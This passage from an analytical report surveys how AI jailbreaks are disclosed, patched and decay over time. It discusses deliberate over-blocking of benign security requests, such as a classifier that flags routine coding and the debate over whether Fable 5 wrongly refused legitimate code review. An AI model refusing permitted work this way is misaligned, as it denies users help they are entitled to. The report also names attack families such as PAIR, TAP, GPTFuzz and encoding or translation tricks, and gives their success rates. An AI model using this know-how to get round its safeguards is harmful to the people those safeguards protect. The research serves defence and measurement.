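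Under this scale, publishing a jailbreak makes it more urgent. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets full marks if it is already public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes using the scale to decide how to respond, and promises that Anthropic will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. So public disclosure could speed up a patch by putting pressure on the one company that can make it. Publication also speeds up the correction of a market anomaly, but it does so by bringing in more traders who can correct the price.

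That pressure disappears if the capability gain is zero. The jailbreak is then rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however public it is. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly excluded potentially harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools. A developer can therefore confirm that a failure is real and decide not to fix it. A count of disclosed failures that persist will include some that nobody tried to fix.

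### Choosing a patch

Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that jailbreaks seem to get patched about as quickly as they appear, because companies don't have to retrain the whole model. The quickest patch is a filter that blocks particular text. A classifier takes longer to build but can recognise requests that resemble an attack without copying it. Developers can also train the model to refuse, or wait and put stronger defences in its successor. According to CybersecAsia, OpenAI added more detection systems and layers of defence to GPT-5.6 after Britain's AI safety institute found a universal jailbreak for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, within hours of testing.

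Google has said it decided against running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a good patch can take less time, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen only a few examples.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested methods of this kind against six known families of jailbreak, using three language models, each protected by a separate model that screened incoming requests. For each family that worked on a model, the researchers gave the defence as few as one successful example. Another language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of the attack, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to strengthen the defence. They tested the result with new attacks from the same families and with variants that altered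 the technique, for instance by disguising the request with a different code.

The best of five defences retrained the screening model on the imitations. After one example from each family, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the original techniques and 93.6% for the variants. Without the imitations, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Another defence blocked text that matched automatically written patterns. It also did well against the original techniques but much less well against variants, so the retrained screening model came closer to fixing the technique, in the sense used earlier.

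The best defence refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues had adjusted its threshold to keep refusals at their original level, so it wasn't blocking attacks simply by refusing more requests overall.

This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on how fast a developer can block a known technique. But the test was easier than real life. Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the new defence and looked for a way around it. They warned that an attacker who knew how the defence worked might find one. They also assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is often the hard part.

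Later work has moved the idea into a commercial product. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an existing screening model blocked as few as 12% of attacks of a kind it had not been trained on, while a version designed to learn from new attacks blocked all of them after a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used since April 2026. Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples from customers' live traffic, research papers and security forums. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training samples, and the system retrains the screening model. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

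In two months, Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over. The threats included jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful content, such as help with gambling. This is the closest AI equivalent to arbitrage among these examples, because attackers' attempts provide some of the material for the repairs. But the attackers don't intend to help, and Sangfor pays for the repairs. The figure counts updates that Sangfor released, and attackers may still have found ways around some of them.

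This is consistent with Google's other argument, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that completely preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". A screening model doesn't change the model behind it, so the underlying vulnerability remains. Quanta Magazine also reports a mathematical argument that systems relying on such filters can never be completely safe. Even if a developer can block each new technique within a day, people may keep finding others indefinitely.

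### What holds developers back

Traders leave some pricing errors in place because correcting them costs too much. Patching AI models also has limits, mainly because it can make them refuse legitimate requests.

When attacks are rare, a patch can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a new classifier catches it but also wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. It will block about 50 harmless requests for every attack. A stricter classifier catches more attacks but blocks even more harmless requests for each one. At some point, stopping another attack isn't worth blocking those requests, much as a trader's next purchase eventually costs more than it earns. But the trader pays her own costs, while much of the harm from a patch falls on users and affects the developer only if they complain or leave.

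The problem is especially difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests, such as asking for help finding weaknesses in a program. Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It aims to block the first two, and its classifiers for Fable 5 also block many requests in the third. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a *safety margin*, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier should then unlock only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing it would frustrate users.

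Classifiers also cost money to build and run. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, moving staff from other teams. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* reports that Anthropic considered an earlier prototype impractical to deploy because it refused too many harmless queries and used too much computing power.

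A company that runs a model on its own computers can patch it for every user at once. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it can't recall the copies. It can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it, whereas a trader can't keep buying at an old price after the market has corrected it.

Fear of lawsuits might also discourage developers from patching, or at least from acknowledging that they need to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer's written record of its model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, a position it later retreated from. This is evidence that liability worries developers, but it doesn't establish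 that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted security partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government used export-control powers on 12 June to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

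Accounts differ on what Anthropic knew and when. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". In its statement that day, Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It objected that if every company had to withdraw models over findings like this, nearly all new releases would stop.

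Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, questioned whether there had been a failure at all. Anthropic had shown her the report privately, and she said the company wasn't paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. By her account, Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls.

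This was a jailbreak if Fable 5 was right to refuse the review, because a change of wording then got around its safeguards. If finding and fixing these flaws was legitimate work, the refusal was the mistake. Anthropic took a position between these. It called the behaviour a borderline case that its safeguards blocked out of caution, and accepted that the technique had bypassed them. When it tested other models on the same code, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

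Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique described in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Miami Herald. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

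The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, and Anthropic gave no figure for other ways of getting the same help. If "fixed" means blocking that technique, the figure is enough to reject the strongest version of Moussouris's prediction, that the behaviour couldn't be fixed. Her prediction about the drawbacks of a fix was correct. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is the daily work of defence, as Luta Security replied in July. Moussouris added that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5, and that attackers could still use foreign and open-weight models. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders can't judge whether the patch was worth it.

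Under the draft severity scale, Anthropic might not have needed to patch the jailbreak. If weaker models could do everything it unlocked, the capability gain was at or near zero, and a score of zero would make the jailbreak informational. Anthropic still patched it within three weeks, while the government was keeping one of the company's most advanced models off the market. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI described something far more dangerous, and no government had acted on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, also explains why Anthropic's reporting programmes differ. After the Fable 5 affair, the company opened a programme through which anybody can report cyber jailbreaks without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but it kept its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons closed.

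## How long do disclosed jailbreaks stay usable?

The exact wording of a popular jailbreak often stops working when the developer releases a new model. Automated methods that write new wordings have lasted much longer, and some worked almost as well a year after publication. Researchers disagree about whether newer models are harder to jailbreak in general. They test different attacks and define success differently.

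### Prompts that circulated in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The researchers tested these jailbreaks on six models, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy covered, such as malware and hate speech.

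Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Those 240 days measure how long the prompt circulated, and a prompt can stay on a forum long after it stops working. These five were also the best of 1,405, so their survival is weak evidence of how long a typical jailbreak lasts. Some prompts were updated over time, with 28 accounts improving theirs for over 100 days.

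After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, 71% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The safeguard depended heavily on exact wording, so the techniques behind the prompts still worked after small changes. The most effective prompts succeeded 48% of the time as written, 78% after the researchers changed one word in twenty, and 86% after they changed one in ten.

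### The same attacks every two weeks

A single before-and-after test can't tell whether jailbreaks fade gradually or stop working all at once. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. They used 160 forbidden questions, and a language model judged the answers. Some of the attacks were prompts that people had written by hand, and others disguised the request by encoding or translating it. The rest were automated, including three that recur in later research:

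- *GPTFuzz* makes random changes to hand-written jailbreaks and keeps the ones that work.
- *PAIR* has one language model write prompts for another and revise them after each reply.
- *TAP* extends PAIR by exploring several lines of revision at once.

The main change on GPT-3.5 came on 16 February, when OpenAI switched the model behind that name from a version dated June 2023 to one dated January 2024. Success rates then declined for every attack except PAIR. The hand-written prompts and most of the disguised requests largely stopped working, while GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP stayed fairly stable.

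GPT-4 stayed on the same June 2023 version for all seven months, and only two of the 12 attacks became slightly less successful. The jailbreaks were public the whole time, but most kept working because the model hardly changed. Unlike a market anomaly, which can shrink a little with every trade, a jailbreak can work equally well for months and then suddenly stop working.

Chu and colleagues also tested three successive small chat models from Meta: Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3 (April 2024) and Llama 3.1 (July 2024). The results differ sharply between types of attack:

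| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the plain question) | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| AIM, a hand-written prompt | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| LAA, an automated search that starts from a fixed prompt | 88% | 88% | 55% |
| GPTFuzz | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |

AIM comes from a website that stopped updating in May 2023, so it was public before any of these models. On Llama 3 it did worse than asking the question plainly, and no jailbreak in the table comes closer to disappearing completely. Chu and colleagues think models like Llama 3 recognise such prompts and refuse whatever comes with them.

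LAA came out in April 2024, the same month as Llama 3, and its success rate fell by more than a third on the next model. The success rates of PAIR and TAP barely changed. The Zulu attack became more successful without anyone improving it, probably because the newer models understood Zulu better.

Chu and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar an attack's prompts are to one another. Hand-written prompts, and automated attacks that start from them, produce similar text that a filter can learn to spot. When the researchers combined eight defences, the average success rate across nine models fell from 87% to zero for LAA, the most successful attack on undefended models, and from 62% to zero for AIM. PAIR still succeeded 16% of the time and TAP 19%. A high success rate against undefended models is therefore a poor guide to how long an attack will last.

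Measuring decay also depends on how often models answer without a jailbreak, which the first row of the table shows. They answered over a third of the questions, mainly because the set includes subjects such as political campaigning, which developers' policies forbid but models often help with. For questions about illegal activities, they answered an average of 3%. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time on the full set may therefore work no better than asking directly.

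### Models from before and after publication

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. They conclude that updates don't consistently make models more robust. That conclusion combines jailbreak tests with tests of whether altered text makes a model misclassify a sentence and whether a model prefers a false answer to a true one. The GPT-3.5 version that resisted jailbreaks best did worst on the other two, so the jailbreak results should be considered separately.

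For those, Liu and colleagues used GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP with the question set and scoring instructions from *JailbreakRadar*. The preprint, *Robustness Over Time* (2023), which the researchers have since updated, gives refusal rates for every version. Subtracting these from 100% and averaging the three attacks gives the following success rates for the GPT and Qwen models and for the chat versions of Llama:

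| Models | Average attack success, oldest version first |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023, November 2023, January 2024) | 77%, 56%, 74% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023, November 2023, January 2024, April 2024) | 56%, 47%, 33%, 50% |
| GPT-4o (May, August and November 2024) | 82%, 68%, 63% |
| Llama, small chat models (2, 3) | 42%, 35% |
| Llama, 70B chat models (2, 3) | 45%, 45% |
| Qwen 7B (1.5, 2, 2.5, 3) | 85%, 85%, 82%, 83% |
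| Qwen 32B (1.5, 2.5, 3) | 80%, 82%, 84% |
| Qwen 72B (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 74%, 80%, 80% |

Jailbreaks succeeded less often against the last version of each GPT family than against the first. But the first GPT-4o was easier to jailbreak than any version of GPT-4, so the protection OpenAI had built up in GPT-4 did not fully carry over to GPT-4o.

Later versions of the same model could also lose protection. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 has the same date as the ChatGPT release that blocked most of Shen and colleagues' prompts. GPTFuzz succeeded 86% of the time on the June version, 44% on the November version, and 75% on the January version. Tests that ended in November would have shown a fix, but most of the improvement was gone less than three months later.

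GPTFuzz became public in September 2023, PAIR in October and TAP in December. OpenAI released the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before all three attacks were public, and the versions from January 2024 onwards afterwards. The attacks' average success rate on GPT-3.5 went from 77% before disclosure to 74% after. On GPT-4 it fell from 56% to 33% with the January version, then rose to 50% with the April version. With 160 questions, each attack's success rate has a standard error of up to four percentage points, so the change on GPT-3.5 could easily be chance. The comparison also covers only three techniques, and it can't show how the models would have changed if the attacks had stayed secret.

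The Qwen results are the clearest case of persistence. Between versions 1.5 and 3, Alibaba raised the 7B model's refusal rate for forbidden requests made without any of the three attacks from 25% to 91%, but the attacks still worked almost as often. PAIR succeeded 82% of the time on a model released in 2025, more than a year after the attack was published.

Alibaba could probably have done more to protect Qwen 2 against the three attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on about 20,000 more safety examples, it became much better at resisting all three, but worse at three of the classification tasks. That may be one reason developers don't keep adding such training.

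### A study that finds newer models safer

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reported a more hopeful result, with jailbreak success rates falling in newer models, most clearly within the same family. The study applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 malicious questions and sent the resulting 660 attacks to 12 models, four from the Llama series and eight from the GPT series.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Huang and colleagues tested no Qwen models, the family in which Liu and colleagues found the least progress. Liu and colleagues also included raw versions of Llama, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against raw Llama 3 70B, compared with 45% against the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. Counting the raw model as an upgrade makes Llama seem to have got worse. The chat models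 alone show a modest improvement at the smaller size and none at the larger one.

If the Qwen and raw Llama models are excluded, Liu and colleagues' results tend to support Huang and colleagues' conclusion. All three GPT families finished lower than they started. But the jump between GPT-4 and GPT-4o remains, and the larger Llama chat model shows no average improvement.

The choice of attacks probably matters more. PAIR is the only method in both studies. Liu and colleagues used the same three attacks that stayed stable when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 in February 2024. Huang and colleagues' 11 methods include hand-written prompts and several ways of disguising a request, the types that lost the most effectiveness in that change. A developer that blocked familiar prompts and disguises but not PAIR would look much safer in Huang and colleagues' study but hardly safer in Liu and colleagues' study.

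The studies also seem to differ in whether an attack could adapt to its target. Huang and colleagues used either Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini to help generate their prompts, then sent the same prompts to all 12 models. Liu and colleagues say their attacks used the target's replies to improve each prompt, but they don't clearly say whether they restarted this process for every version.

*JailbreakRadar* reports that PAIR succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-4 when it generated prompts for that model. When Chu and colleagues reused prompts that PAIR had generated for Vicuna, an open model, the rate was 40%, almost the same as for plain questions (38%). Reusing old prompts tests only whether those particular prompts still work, so a technique can appear to have stopped working when it only needs to be run again on the new model.

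None of these repeated tests includes a Claude or Gemini model, so they can't show how long jailbreaks last on Anthropic's models or Google's current ones. The tests also aren't fully independent, because Shen, Chu and Liu all worked with colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, and two of the three studies share a question set and scoring method.

### When the judge changes

That scoring method is the other likely source of disagreement. Under Chu and colleagues' instructions, a response succeeds if it contains any relevant information or shows willingness to help, as long as it does more than repeat the question. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer to the original malicious question. Their judge, JailMeter, removes padding such as role-play and disclaimers, then checks whether the rest answers the question.

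To compare judges, Huang and colleagues took responses from GPT-4o mini, removed the obvious refusals, and had people label 330 of the rest. The labellers found 73 successes. The published precision and recall figures imply these counts for three automated judges:

| Judge | Responses counted as successes | Human labellers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| JailMeter, from Huang and colleagues | 74 | 69 |
| HarmBench, an older benchmark | 112 | 59 |
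| *JailbreakRadar*, from Chu and colleagues | 305 | 72 |

One automated judge gave the same 330 responses a success rate of 22%, and another gave them 92%. Other judges counted too few successes rather than too many. When Huang and colleagues reran Shen and colleagues' scoring method, it found none of the 73 successes.

The gap between judges should be smaller on an ordinary mix of responses than the table suggests. The comparison leaves out easy cases, and it favours JailMeter because the labellers followed JailMeter's definition of success. In Chu and colleagues' own check, on 640 randomly chosen responses, their judge agreed with human labellers 95% of the time. Those labellers applied a looser definition, and any plain refusals in a random sample are easy to score. Huang and colleagues also ran all these instructions on GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4 Turbo that Chu and colleagues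 used.

A lenient judge can hide progress. If a newer model replies politely to a jailbreak but gives only generalities, the reply may still count as a success under the looser definition, so the model looks no safer than one that gives full instructions. This could be one reason why Liu and colleagues, who used the same judging instructions as Chu and colleagues, found so little improvement.

A strict judge has a different weakness, which is that it can count incompetence as safety. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted jailbreaks only because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions. But newer models are usually more capable, which should raise jailbreak success rates under a strict judge. The rates fell anyway, which makes the improvement more believable. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from scoring, someone would need to rescore Liu and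 colleagues' saved responses with JailMeter.

Changing the judge between studies can also make a jailbreak appear to decay when it hasn't. Huang and colleagues found that some methods did far worse than their inventors had reported. Many of these methods rewrite or break up the forbidden request, which can change its meaning, so a model may end up answering a harmless question. Earlier judges often counted such answers as successes, but JailMeter doesn't.

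A change of judge can make a jailbreak seem to have weakened more than it has. For example, a paper might report a 90% success rate using a lenient judge, and two years later another team might get 30% using a strict judge on a newer model. If the strict judge would have given 35% in the original test, the jailbreak has lost only about a seventh of its power, rather than the two-thirds you get by comparing 90% with 30%.

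This resembles the statistical bias in finance, where luck inflates the return in an anomaly's original study. In both fields, the inflated starting figure makes the later fall look bigger. The effect of luck tends to disappear once economists look at new data, but a lenient judge will keep inflating figures until somebody replaces it. The jailbreak bias is easier to correct in one respect, because researchers who saved the original responses can score them again, while economists can't rerun past markets to see what an anomaly would have earned with average luck.

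### Measuring decay as a half-life

A half-life is a compact way to describe how fast something fades. If S(t) is the share of a jailbreak's original success rate that remains after t months, and h is its half-life in months, then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a jailbreak's success rate falls from 80% to 20% in 12 months. A quarter of the original rate remains, so S(12) = 1/4 = 2^(−2). Then 12/h = 2, and the half-life h is 6 months. Under the formula, the success rate would be 10% after another 6 months.

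The formula assumes that a jailbreak loses the same proportion of its success every month, but real success rates change mainly when a developer releases something new, and they can rise again. GPTFuzz's results on GPT-3.5 give a half-life of about 5 months between the June and November 2023 versions, but 39 months between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions. One attack's half-life also doesn't predict another's. Between the first and last versions of GPT-4o, the half-life was about 8 months for GPTFuzz, 23 for TAP and 30 for PAIR.

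The formula also assumes that success eventually falls to zero. If a model answers 40% of the questions without any jailbreak, a fall in the jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 40% counts as one half-life, even though the jailbreak has lost all its advantage. It would be better to measure the decay of the difference between the success rates with and without the jailbreak.

Even a well-measured half-life applies only at the level measured, such as exact prompts or the techniques that produce them. An exact prompt may fail on the day a developer adds a filter, while the technique behind it keeps working for years. An average over both has no single half-life. For example, a collection could be half exact prompts with a half-life of 1 month and half techniques with a half-life of 24 months, all with the same initial success rate. A half-life calculated from the average success rate after 1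 month would be 2.3 months. The same calculation would give 8.0 months after 12 months and 14.4 months after 36. The estimate rises because the exact prompts stop working sooner and the average increasingly reflects the techniques, even though each jailbreak's own half-life stays the same.

Attacks that their finders keep secret never enter the public record, so no half-life calculated from published jailbreaks includes them.

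The underlying weakness may not decay at all. A technique's success rate can fall to zero while the model remains just as vulnerable to a different technique. At least one attack succeeded 55% of the time or more on each of the nine models that Chu and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.1, on which AIM never worked.

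## Why are known jailbreaks closed at some developers and open at others?

In July 2026, researchers ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks, built mostly from public techniques, on models from four developers. None worked on two of the models, but hundreds worked on each of the other two. All four developers could read the same research, so publishing a technique isn't enough to get it blocked. The difference seems to come mostly from how hard each developer has worked to block a particular kind of misuse, though the evidence for this is indirect.

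### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, ranks developers' safeguards on a public leaderboard. For the first edition, Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as ways of framing or disguising a request (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Most came from papers, code repositories and forums. The team adapted most of them instead of copying them, because it expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in wide circulation. The test therefore measured whether developers had blocked known techniques more than whether they had blocked specific published prompts.

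The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) chose another 500. The attacks asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with explosives, or with cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers dropped any attack that failed on more than half of a small sample of requests. They called an attack universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five areas. An answer counted as a success only if an automated judge found it helpful, relevant and reasonably complete.

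| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Another estimate discounts near-duplicate attacks and adds the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably. It ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology because no attack on either model was universal there.

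The counts in the table reflect jailbreaks rather than a general tendency to answer harmful requests. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. The counts are probably too low for Grok and Gemini, because in a sample of 600 attempts the judge missed 24% of the successes that people identified and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

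FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted copy of its report before publication so they could correct factual errors and improve their security. The published version includes no replies from them.

### What "none found" rules out

If a share p of all possible random combinations were universal against Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random draws would miss them all would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The test therefore makes it unlikely that more than three combinations in a thousand are universal. But the building blocks allow over 100 million combinations, so 300,000 universal ones could still exist. All 500 expert attacks also failed, which makes such a large number less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

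FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, such as PAIR and TAP, which were among the attacks that lasted best when Chu and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024. The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore covers only fixed prompts, which tend to stop working soonest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. In its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI acknowledges that its result is "not a certificate of safety". The test can find known weaknesses, but a model that passes may have others.

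Government investigators had more success, but they needed only one usable plan per platform, not a method that worked on most requests. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how the US Government Accountability Office bypassed safeguards on four major platforms and obtained plans for building a bomb or attacking the electrical grid. *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that each platform took under 12 hours. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety. The investigators ran these tests in spring 2026, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out.

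### Old jailbreaks on newer models

FAR.AI found a clearer case of neglect in China. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak that someone had written for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media, and tried it unchanged on the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro had refused every harmful request they made directly, but it answered all of them when they used the old prompt, even though blocking one known prompt is about the easiest patch there is.

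The French company Giskard compared more developers, testing well-documented jailbreaks on models from eight companies (Berenstein, 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*). Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attacks. Every Google model except the new Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than half, and some resisted as few as 27%. Google DeepMind helped fund the benchmark, so a bias against Google seems unlikely. Gemini 3.0 Pro's result suggests that Google had improved its defences by late 2025, but nearly half of FAR.AI's expert attacks still succeeded against the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

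Barton-Cooper tested a single jailbreak prompt on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. He counted an answer as a success only if it got the top score for being specific and helpful. The prompt worked every time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, but never on the later Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. It worked almost every time on the DeepSeek models and on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but never on Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.1. On Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it worked about 20% of the time, and never when the model reasoned at length before answering.

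Anthropic's improvement came before the public knew of this prompt. Barton-Cooper found it in September 2025, began reporting it privately that month, and published his results only after FAR.AI's leaderboard appeared in July 2026. He still hasn't released the prompt. But other researchers had already published every technique it uses, and Anthropic had introduced its classifiers in May 2025. Anthropic may have blocked the prompt by defending against those techniques, although private reports could have helped too.

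Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when Barton-Cooper first tried the prompt in autumn 2025, but later Grok models were much more resistant to it. SpaceXAI may have patched the jailbreak without replying to the email, or improved its defences for other reasons. The prompt's failure was weak evidence that Grok was secure overall, since 385 of FAR.AI's 500 expert attacks worked on Grok 4.5. The same was true of Kimi, since FAR.AI reported in November 2026 that one short, fixed piece of text got harmful help from Kimi K3.1 Pro on up to 99.4% of requests.

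### A resemblance to stock markets

Jacobs and Müller found that anomaly returns fell reliably after publication in only one of 39 stock markets, which they attribute partly to barriers between countries. Known jailbreaks are similar in that every developer can read about them, but only some fix them.

The barriers to outside correction are higher in AI than in stock markets. If a country opens its stock market, foreign traders can correct its prices, but Anthropic can't patch xAI's Grok. Attackers can also switch freely to the weakest model, so the average fix rate across developers is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get.

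### Comparing areas within one model

The leaderboard offers a way to test several explanations at once, because the same model can be well defended in one area and weak in another. FAR.AI recorded how often each company's system blocked a plain request before the model began to answer. These are averages over the two sets of requests that FAR.AI used:

| Area | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
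|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI can build such a block, since they had one for biology, the only area where their models had no universal jailbreak. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened this defence recently. Ten expert attacks were universal in biology on the previous model, Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was at least as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3.

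Defence against jailbreaks depends on more than blocking plain requests, however. Grok blocked 39% of the chemical requests, yet by the more careful estimate chemistry was its cheapest area to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost none of them at this stage and still had no universal jailbreak. OpenAI must have been stopping attacks elsewhere, through the model's training or through checks on its reasoning and answers.

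### Capability, open weights and the law

General ability alone can't explain why Gemini and Grok resisted jailbreaks only in biology, because a model's general ability is the same whether someone asks about germs or explosives. Both models also recognised the danger in other subjects. When FAR.AI asked them to classify the 360 requests, Gemini either labelled each one harmful or blocked it, and Grok did so for all but one. Berenstein found no meaningful link between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks. Smaller models sometimes did better against encoded requests, probably because they couldn't decode them.

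Capability may still help a little. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, about his team's work at Britain's AI Security Institute, described data from a public jailbreaking competition in which more capable models were slightly harder to break. Extended reasoning also helped in some of Barton-Cooper's tests. It cut his prompt's success rate on Kimi K2.5 from 99.4% to 23.5%, but it made Google's Gemini 2.5 models less safe because they used the extra reasoning to give more detailed harmful answers.

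Open weights matter more, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters. Gleave said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. The strongest closed models take his team weeks. But all four models on the leaderboard are closed, so open weights can't explain the differences between them. Open weights also don't fully explain DeepSeek's failure, because Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter.

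Legal exposure is harder to test, but it is an unlikely reason for such large differences, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are all American companies facing broadly similar laws. Government pressure led Anthropic to add a classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026, but it can't explain the company's earlier defences. FAR.AI tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released before the government's order, and found no universal jailbreak.

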